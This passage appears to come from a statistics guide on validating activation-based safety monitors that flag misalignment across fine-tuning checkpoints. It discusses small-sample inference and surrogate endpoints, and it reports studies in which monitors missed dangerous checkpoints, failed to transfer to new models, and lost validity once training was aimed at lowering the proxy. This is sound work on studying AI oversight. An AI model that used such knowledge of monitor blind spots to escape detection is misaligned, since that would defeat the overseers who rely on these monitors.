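The usual fitting method, *maximum likelihood*, chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable. It underestimates variances because it treats the estimated average as the true one when measuring scatter. For the five slopes, it divides 0.64 by 5 instead of 4, which gives a τ of 0.32 instead of 0.37. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) corrects most of this bias by removing the average and the other fixed effects before estimating the variances. lme4 uses REML by default for linear regressions,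 but some other programs default to maximum likelihood.

Even with REML, an interval from few models is too narrow if it uses the normal multiplier of 1.96. When slopes differ by much more than their standard errors, a nominal 95% interval from five models contains the population average slope only 88% of the time with REML and 85% with plain maximum likelihood.

The *t* distribution fixes this, provided that it has the right number of degrees of freedom. A simple rule is the number of models minus the number of model-level predictors minus one. This gives 4 for the average within-model slope from five models and 3 for the between-model slope. Unbalanced data have no exact answer. *Satterthwaite's method* approximates one from how uncertain the squared standard error is:

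$$\text{df} \approx \frac{2V^2}{\text{Var}(\hat V)},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the estimated slope and $\hat V$ its estimate. As Schielzeth and Forstmeier explain, the result should be close to the number of individuals when their slopes differ a lot and close to the number of measurements when they hardly differ. After a singular fit, the software therefore counts checkpoints as if they were models, and the analyst should override it.

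The *Kenward–Roger method* adjusts the degrees of freedom in a similar way and also enlarges the standard error, to allow for the uncertainty in the estimated variances. With the R package lmerTest, the command is

`summary(fit, ddf = "Kenward-Roger")`

*Harnessing Available Evidence in Single-Case Experimental Studies* covers experiments that follow a few people over many time points, much as a study might follow a few models over many checkpoints. It recommends REML and cites a comparison of five methods for choosing the degrees of freedom. In that comparison, the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods gave appropriate confidence intervals. The other three improved as the number of people grew but remained biased. *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian and restricted maximum likelihood estimation* (Grantham, Kasza and colleagues, 2022) warns that standard analyses give too many false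 positives in trials with few clusters, even with REML.

Neither method helps if the variability of a model's risk depends on its proxy score. Zhang and Lai (2024) simulated data with 15 clusters in *Evaluating two small-sample corrections for fixed-effects standard errors and inferences*. Kenward–Roger kept the false-positive rate near 4% for the within-cluster slope, but the rate for the between-cluster slope rose to 12.9% when the clusters furthest from average on the predictor also varied most. Models with extreme proxy scores could easily have unusually variable risk.

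lmerTest offers these corrections only for linear regressions, not for logistic regressions on counts. For yes-or-no outcomes with 12 clinics, Hyun and colleagues used a version of the simple rule, subtracting the number of clinic-level parameters from the number of clinics. False positives were then 6.0% to 6.8%, which is slightly high but tolerable.

### Why ordinary cluster-robust errors and the bootstrap fail

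*Cluster-robust standard errors* are popular because they make no assumption about how a model's checkpoints are related. They treat each model as a cluster and use its residuals to estimate how much the slope would vary in new samples. But the line was fitted to those same models, so the residuals are too small, and so are the standard errors. This bias is negligible with many models but not with five.

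The *cluster bootstrap* draws models at random with replacement, recomputes the average slope, and repeats this thousands of times. Five models allow only 126 different combinations, and three models allow ten. No combination contains a model more extreme than those observed, so the bootstrap also understates the scatter.

For the five-slope example, all of these methods can be compared.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the average slope |
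|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cluster-robust, normal multiplier | 0.160 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| Cluster-robust with the factor $J/(J-1)$ on the variance, normal multiplier | 0.179 | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| Cluster bootstrap, middle 95% of the resampled averages | 0.160 | 0.08 to 0.70 |
| *t* test on the five slopes | 0.179 | −0.10 to 0.90 |

The first three intervals exclude zero and the last one includes it, so whether the study reports a working proxy would depend on the choice of method. The problem gets worse if one model's proxy moved much further than the others, because the fitted line then passes close to that model's point and its residual is almost zero.

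Zhang and Lai tested a better version, CR2, which adjusts both the standard error and the degrees of freedom and is in the R package clubSandwich. In the case where Kenward–Roger gave 12.9% false positives, CR2 gave 5.7%. Their smallest simulated study had 15 clusters, though, so this is weak evidence about how CR2 performs with five. Another small-sample correction did less well for Hyun and colleagues, with false positive rates between 6.7% and 12.3% in their 12 clinics.

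### Priors on the slope spread

A Bayesian analysis avoids an estimate of exactly zero by starting from a prior distribution for τ. A common choice is the *half-normal* distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. It makes very large values unlikely but rules out none. *DEPART*, for example, puts half-normal priors on the spread of its random effects. In brms, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 is

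`prior(normal(0, 0.5), class = "sd", group = "model", coef = "ckpt_dev")`

This prior has about 95% of its probability below 0.98. The analyst can choose the scale from the units of the data. If the proxy moves about ten points in a run and two models' slopes differ by 1, their changes in risk will differ by about ten percentage points. Someone who considers larger differences rare could reasonably use a scale of 0.5.

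With five models, the prior affects the conclusion. The results below are for the five-slope example, with a flat prior on the average slope.

| Scale of the prior on τ | Median estimate of τ | 95% interval for the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | −0.13 to 0.93 |

Only the narrowest prior gives an interval that excludes zero, and that prior is based on the assumption that models are fairly similar. The assumption may be defensible if earlier studies of similar proxies support it. Otherwise the analyst should fix the prior before seeing the risk data and report the results under at least one wider prior.

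### What to report with three or four models

With three or four models, it is best to give up on the population average. The analyst can instead fit a separate slope to each model, for example with

`lm(risk ~ model + model:ckpt_dev, data = d)`

if each model has one run, and report every slope with its own interval, corrected for autocorrelation. A plot of the individual lines is more useful than a summary. The conclusion should name the models: "the proxy followed risk in A and B but not in C". *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* similarly treats its six models as fixed effects, since its aim is to compare those six.

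Finding slopes of the same sign in so few models is weak evidence about other models. If positive and negative slopes were equally common in the population, three models would all have slopes of the same sign 25% of the time, and four models 12.5% of the time. The probability falls below 5% only with six or more models.

A small study is much better at refuting a general claim than at establishing one. If a developer says that a proxy works as an alarm in every model, one model with a precisely estimated slope near zero is enough to disprove the claim.

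### Extra seeds and related models

Repeating a run with a new seed is often easier than adding a model. With $R$ runs per model, the variance of the average slope becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar b) = \frac{1}{J}\left(\tau_{\text{model}}^2 + \frac{\tau_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma^2/S}{R}\right),$$

so extra runs reduce everything except the differences between models. Suppose that the earlier τ² of 0.09 consists of 0.06 between models and 0.03 between runs. With five models, going from one run to four narrows the half-width from 0.54 to 0.38. Even unlimited runs would only bring it to 0.30, about what ten models achieve with one run each.

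Extra seeds show whether a result was an accident of one run. But fine-tuning runs with different seeds all start from the same network, so they don't show how another network would behave. A new pre-training seed produces a different network, although one with the same design and usually the same data.

Networks that differ only in their random seed can be very similar. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 saved networks. Of these, 1,314 come from three architectures, each trained with six seeds and saved at 73 checkpoints. They measured how closely each network's word probabilities follow simple statistics such as word frequency. The curves for different seeds were nearly identical, apart from small early differences and one outlying checkpoint late in one run. From step 80 onwards,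 the word probabilities from the 18 training runs correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. For a question about models in general, the 1,314 saved networks therefore count as three models at most.

We can't conclude that one seed is enough for safety data. Michaelov and colleagues studied predictions over many thousands of ordinary words, where chance variation tends to average out. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning runs, however, significant misalignment appeared at quite different steps with different seeds of the same model.

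Models with shared ancestry have a similar problem. Two models may descend from the same base network, use the same training data, or learn from the outputs of the same larger model. If the slopes of related models have a correlation of $\rho$, and the sample contains $P$ related pairs, the average slope is only as precise as one from

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J^2}{J + 2P\rho}$$

unrelated models. The table uses ρ = 0.5, which is only an illustration, since few studies have enough families to estimate it.

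| Sample | Models | Related pairs | Equivalent unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DEPART* (four providers) | 7 | 3 | 4.9 |
| *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* (three families) | 6 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Two families of five | 10 | 20 | 3.3 |

The ten models from two families provide less evidence about models in general than the seven from four providers. An analyst with enough families can add a random slope for family. With fewer, it is safer to average the slopes within each family and run the *t* test on the family averages. Two families leave one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7. The resulting wide interval is appropriate, because two families can't support a claim about models in general. It therefore makes sense to choose one model from each of several developers before adding a second from any of them.

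### Planning a study by simulation

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For a balanced design with a linear risk measure, one line of R estimates it:

`mean(replicate(5000, t.test(rnorm(J, b, sqrt(tau^2 + v)))$p.value < 0.05))`

Here `b` is the true average slope and `v` is σ²/S. For a slope of 0.5 with the earlier values of τ and σ²/S, power is about 22% with three models, 50% with five and 90% with ten. Unlimited checkpoints would raise power with five models to about 80%.

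The one-line version ignores autocorrelation, noise in the proxy, low rates and shared ancestry. A fuller simulation takes these steps:

1. Write down the design, including the number of models, families, runs, checkpoints and prompts.
2. Choose the smallest slope that would change a decision. A slope taken from a pilot study is likely to be too optimistic.
3. Set the remaining quantities, such as the slope spread, the residual scatter, the autocorrelation and the noise in both scores. Pilot data help with most of them, but τ needs several values because it is so uncertain.
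4. Draw an intercept and a slope for each model, then generate the true risk at each checkpoint. The proxy is cheap, so its real scores from finished runs can often replace invented ones.
5. Draw the number of misaligned answers from the binomial distribution for the planned number of prompts.
6. Analyse the simulated data exactly as planned, including the rule for singular fits.
7. Repeat at least 1,000 times. Record how often the interval excludes zero, how wide it is on average and how many fits are singular.
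8. Repeat everything with an average slope of zero. If clearly more than 5% of the results are significant, the planned analysis needs fixing before its power means anything.

In a simulation with 1,000 repetitions, a false positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a result of 6% is consistent with a true rate of 5%. Zhang and Lai used 2,500 repetitions for each of 864 combinations of conditions. In one set of results where slopes varied strongly between clusters, the power to detect an average within-cluster slope of 0.3 was about 28% with 15 clusters, 53% with 30 and 75% with 50. Few AI studies could include that many models, so many will be able to detect an average slope only if it is large or if slopes vary little between models.

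Step 3 matters most because if τ is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the power of the ten-model study falls from 90% to about 55%, and a five-model pilot would not be enough to distinguish the two values.

### Two checkpoints of a frontier model

Results by checkpoint are hard to find for the most advanced commercial models. One exception is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested at two checkpoints. The tests measured capability, not a proxy and a risk, but they illustrate how little we can learn from two checkpoints.

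One test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

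The success rate doubled, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.37. A 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts per checkpoint to detect a real change from 30% to 60% with 80% power.

The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done, giving AISI further evidence that the newer one was stronger. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at that attack, combining the results from both attacks gives p ≈ 0.07. AISI's point that a later version of the same model can change an estimate of its capabilities is therefore plausible, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

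More attempts would not make these two checkpoints enough to test a proxy. Even with exact scores, any proxy that happened to rise between the two dates would appear to track the change.

Published results can also mix checkpoints under one name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April. It notes that some benchmark results came from the early version. Someone who took the proxy score from one source and the risk score from another could therefore pair scores from different checkpoints.

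In its May report, AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. Since the estimate used few models, AISI left each one out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a good way to check whether one model drives a result, and it works just as well for proxy slopes. But the range is not a confidence interval, because every repetition uses nearly the same models. In the five-slope example, leaving out one model at a time gives average slopes from 0.28 to 0.53, while the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.90.

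## Applying the result to a model outside the sample

In the five-model example, the 95% interval for the average slope runs from −0.10 to 0.90. Someone who wants to monitor a sixth model needs a different interval, because that model's slope would probably differ from the average even if we knew the average exactly.

### A prediction interval for a new model's slope

A prediction interval allows for two things: the error in the estimated average and the spread of the true slopes around it. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, give a simple version for meta-analysis, which combines separate studies much as the two-stage analysis combines slopes:

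$$\bar b \pm t_{J-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\bar b)^2}.$$

With $J$ = 5 models there are three degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is 3.18. The prediction interval is 0.40 ± 3.18 × √(0.1375 + 0.032), or −0.91 to 1.71. Adding models would shrink the confidence interval for the average slope towards a single point. But if the true standard deviation of the slopes is 0.37, the prediction interval would never get narrower than about −0.33 to 1.13.

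Higgins and colleagues chose $J-2$ degrees of freedom as a compromise, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ. With three models the multiplier is 12.7, so the interval will usually be too wide to rule anything out.

Consistent results and widely scattered results can have the same average and standard error. Higgins and colleagues illustrated this with eight actual trials, whose results showed no sign of real differences, and 80 artificial studies, whose results varied widely. In another example, 14 studies of people with eating disorders gave a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.53 for the average effect, but a prediction interval of −0.01 to 0.74 for a new study.

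A plug-in calculation treats the five slopes' average of 0.40 and spread of 0.37 as exact, and gives a new model a 14% chance of a negative slope. Using the same *t* distribution as the prediction interval raises this to about 20%.

Suppose the sixth model starts with 10% misaligned answers and its proxy then rises by four points. The average slope predicts a risk of 11.6%, but the prediction interval for the slope gives a range of about 6% to 17%. Medical researchers sometimes calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, which *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* describes as the smallest effect on a stand-in outcome that lets one assume an effect on the real outcome. There is no such threshold here because the prediction interval for the slope includes zero, so we can't be confident that the risk has risen however much the proxy rises.

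### Updating with a few checkpoints

A few risk measurements on the new model can help a lot. Suppose they give a slope of −0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. Partial pooling then works as it did for the original models, except that the starting variance is 0.1375 + 0.032 = 0.1695, to include the error in the average:

$$\tilde b_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.40/0.1695 + (-0.2)/0.09}{1/0.1695 + 1/0.09} \approx 0.01, \qquad \text{SD} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.1695 + 1/0.09}} \approx 0.24.$$

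The slope is now about as likely to be negative as positive, so the analyst shouldn't use the proxy as an alarm for this model without more data. If the same estimate of −0.2 had a standard error of 0.1, the combined slope would be −0.17, and the other five models would have little effect on it.

This calculation treats τ as known, which makes the result look too certain. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of similar intervals for individual studies. The intervals contained the true effect much too rarely when the variance between studies was small but not negligible.

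### What "the same population" means

Both calculations assume the new model comes from the same population as the other five. Nobody draws models at random, but Higgins and colleagues argue random sampling isn't necessary. Their Bayesian version requires *exchangeability*, which here means that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one model's slope to be higher than another's.

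A sixth model of similar size that gets the same kind of fine-tuning may be exchangeable with the five in the sample. A model a hundred times larger, or one trained by reinforcement learning, probably isn't. An analyst who can measure the relevant difference can let the slope depend on it, and exchangeability then only has to hold for the remaining variation in slopes. But five models are too few to estimate that dependence well, and a prediction for a much larger model would still be an extrapolation.

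The interval also relies on slopes following a normal distribution. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 95% of true slopes lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average. In the five-model example, that range is −1.26 to 2.06, even if the average and standard deviation are known exactly.

### A monitor moved to unseen models

Nghiem and colleagues tested how a monitor performs on a new model. Their proxy consists of seven measurements of how far a network's activations have shifted. For each starting network, they used pairs of opposite system prompts to find activation directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. At every checkpoint, they averaged the network's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. They divided these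 shifts by the size of the starting activations, which differed about 80-fold between models.

The main experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), seven datasets, three seeds and 13 checkpoints per run. All runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Four datasets were used for calibration (48 runs) and three for testing (36 runs). A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers to 72 questions were misaligned.

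Each model had its own regression for predicting the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. One version used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small. Another used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On the test datasets, the forest missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and falsely flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Ridge missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

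The 1.8% was measured on new datasets but not on new models, because every model had contributed calibration data. The datasets were not entirely new in kind either, since all the dangerous test checkpoints came from training on bad financial or other professional advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it, the forest missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. A likely reason is that a forest cannot predict a risk higher than the highest in its training data, and these models' other calibration runs contained few or no dangerous checkpoints.

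They also trained a monitor on the four smaller models together and applied it to two models with 14 billion parameters. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| New model | Monitor trained on | Forest missed | Ridge missed | Forest AUROC | Ridge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
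| Qwen 2.5 14B | The four smaller models | 100% | 34.5% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Its own calibration runs | 16.4% | 30.9% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Phi-4 14B | The four smaller models | 0% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4 14B | Its own calibration runs | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The forest had been far better than ridge on the four calibration models but was useless on Qwen 14B until it was refitted. Both transferred well to Phi-4, where the forest raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe checkpoints and ridge on 14.7%. Surprisingly, Qwen 14B is a larger model from the same family as one of the calibration models, while Phi-4 is not from the same family as any of them. A monitor may therefore fail to transfer even within a family. Two new models are too few to show how often transfer fails, since one failure in two gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 99% for the failure rate.

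Even on familiar models, the monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, its alarm came at the same checkpoint as the measured danger in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute screen that triggers a full evaluation.

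### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

Suppose that on a new model the true risk is related to the monitor's prediction by

$$\text{true risk} = a + c\times\text{predicted risk}.$$

The parameter $a$ shifts the intercept and $c$ changes the scale. As long as $c$ is positive, neither affects the ranking of checkpoints, so the AUROC stays the same. But an alarm set at a predicted 6% corresponds to a true 6% only if $a$ and $c$ together leave that value unchanged, as they do when $a = 0$ and $c = 1$.

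Nghiem and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they applied the LoRA-calibrated forests to runs of the same four models with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The AUROC was still 0.93, but the monitors missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Lowering the alarm level from a predicted 6% to 3.5% cut the misses to 8.9%, with false alarms for 2.6% of safe checkpoints, so the original predictions were too low. They link this to the pace of training, because activation drift builds up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levels off within ten under full fine-tuning. They chose the 3.5% level using the test results, so the results at that level help diagnose the problem but are not a fair measure of how well a recalibrated monitor would perform.

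If the monitor predicts 3.5% when the true risk is 6%, its predictions could be too low everywhere by 2.5 percentage points, or by a factor of about 1.7. At a true risk of 20%, it would predict 17.5% in the first case and 11.7% in the second. An analyst therefore needs labelled checkpoints at both low and high risk to recalibrate the monitor.

Different models may also need corrections in opposite directions, which no common threshold can provide. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four smaller models on stories about extreme sports, some reckless and some careful. The ridge monitor ranked every dangerous Mistral checkpoint above every safe one but still flagged all 45 safe ones, so Mistral needed a higher threshold. Qwen needed a lower one, because the monitor missed all eight of its dangerous checkpoints despite an AUROC of 0.99.

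A new threshold also can't fix a poor ranking. On Qwen 14B, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the transferred forest missed 38.2% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 18.2% for ridge. Either the relation between proxy and risk had changed, or the forest had learned details specific to the calibration models.

A monitor that measures change since the start of a run can also miss misalignment already present in the starting network, whose drift is zero by definition. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor never fired on such runs, and refitting it did not restore a usable balance between misses and false alarms.

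### Leaving out one model at a time

*Leave-one-model-out validation* estimates how well the result will transfer to a new model before one is available. The analyst removes one model and all its runs, fits on the remaining models, predicts the removed model's risk and compares the prediction with its data, then repeats this for every other model. The fitting includes choosing the layer, the scaling and the alarm threshold, because any choice that uses the removed model's risk data makes the test too easy.

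| Removed model | Average slope of the other four | Its own slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.1 | −0.38 |
| E | 0.53 | −0.1 | −0.63 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.45, which is larger than the average slope. The prediction has the right sign for four models and the wrong sign for E. The average slope doesn't depend on any single model, but it predicts the slopes of individual models poorly.

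Removing random checkpoints instead would give a much better result that means little, because the monitor's fitting data would still include neighbouring checkpoints of the same run. *Latent Undertow* (2026) shows how large the difference can be for datasets. It tested probes, which are classifiers that read a network's activations, on 29 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, the standard deviation of accuracy between folds was about 0.01. When the test left out whole datasets, it was 0.25 to 0.30, so performance depended mostly on which dataset was removed. The paper also keeps the probe's threshold fixed, since adjusting it for each removed dataset would test the probe and the adjustment together.

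Simpler monitors may lose less accuracy when the data change. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained safety probes on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, in nine models. On familiar benchmarks, a simple probe based on class averages had an AUROC 0.043 lower than more carefully fitted probes. On unseen benchmarks, it matched a fitted multi-layer probe at 0.889. Ridge's advantage over the forest on Qwen 14B fits this pattern.

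A new model often comes with new data, so *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests its probes on a new dataset within one model, then on a new dataset and a new model together. If the sample contains several models from one family and the monitor is meant for other families, the analyst should hold out one whole family at a time. The analyst can also compute a prediction interval for the results. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* uses the formula above to estimate measures such as AUROC in a new but similar setting.

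### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with *surrogate endpoints*, outcomes they can measure sooner or more easily than the one that matters. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) proposed testing them at two levels. The patient-level test checks whether patients with a better surrogate outcome also have a better final outcome, after adjusting for treatment and trial. The trial-level test checks whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the final outcome. An R², the share of variation explained, measures the association at each level.

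| Surrogate and final outcome | Units compared | Trial-level R² | Patient-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until ovarian cancer progresses, and survival | 50 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Change in vision at 6 months, and at 12 months | 36 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Buyse and colleagues accepted the first surrogate and rejected the second. Most of the units are treatment centres, because the cancer data came from only four trials and the eye data from one.

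A single clinical trial can establish a patient-level association, but it can't give a prediction interval for the treatment effect in a new trial. Similarly, a thousand checkpoints of one model can't give a prediction interval for another model's slope. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* allows these relationships to differ between classes of treatment, much as a random slope differs between models.

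However, the trial-level association compares effects of treatment, so it differs from the between-model slope, which compares average scores. The closest AI equivalent would be a test of whether changes to training that raise the proxy more also raise the risk more, with each effect measured against a control run. Trials also randomly assign treatments to separate patients, whereas successive checkpoints are states of one network and usually have no control group.

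The extreme-sports experiment comes closest to a trial, because the reckless and careful versions used the same prompts and differed only in the answers. Average misalignment reached 7.4% to 26.4% with the reckless version and stayed below 0.5% with the careful one. For Llama, the careful version produced 72% as much drift as the reckless one, but the forest's predicted risk was only 21% as high. The seven numbers therefore distinguished harmful training from training in general better than the amount of drift did. But four models with three seeds each are a small sample compared with the 50 units in the cancer example.

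*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely used ranking of evidence, with biological plausibility at the bottom, patient-level association in the middle and trial-level association at the top. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* gives examples of the top two levels. It cites randomised trials that link treatment effects on systolic blood pressure to effects on mortality, but only an observational association between parathyroid hormone and deaths and major clinical events. By this standard, a within-model slope from ordinary training runs is middle-level evidence.

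### Training against the proxy

The distinction matters most when a developer tries to lower the proxy. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* points out that a treatment may change only the intermediate outcome, even if patients with a better intermediate outcome usually do better. Buyse and colleagues mention encainide and flecainide, two drugs that US regulators approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but that turned out to be harmful.

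A proxy can fail in the same way. Suppose its score is the sum of a harmful disposition and a harmless writing style, and risk rises by 0.75 percentage points for each point of the disposition. In ordinary runs only the disposition changes, so the slope is 0.75. A developer then adds a penalty on the proxy to the training objective, and the score falls by ten points, two from the disposition and eight from the style. Risk falls by 1.5 percentage points, not the 7.5 that the old slope predicts. The slope is now 0.15, although the original estimate was correct for ordinary runs.

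Milder forms of optimisation cause problems too. If a developer saves many checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest score, part of that low score is measurement error. With a within-model reliability of 0.5, a checkpoint that scores four points below the model's average has a true score only two points below it, on average. A team that keeps adjusting its training recipe until the proxy stops flagging the model is also optimising against the proxy, even if the proxy is never part of the training objective.

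Optimisation doesn't always break the relation, as the GradShield filter showed for refusals. But a developer who plans to train against a proxy should still treat such runs as a new population and measure their risk directly. If the data include runs with and without the penalty, the regression can estimate how much the slope changes:

`risk ~ model_mean + run_dev + ckpt_dev * penalised + (1 + ckpt_dev * penalised | model) + (1 | run)`

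Here `penalised` is 1 for runs trained against the proxy and 0 for the others, and the coefficient of `ckpt_dev:penalised` is the average change in the within-run slope under the penalty. With few models, the random-effects structure may need simplifying. The estimate applies to the penalty strength the developer tested, and a stronger penalty could change the proxy in ways the weaker one did not.
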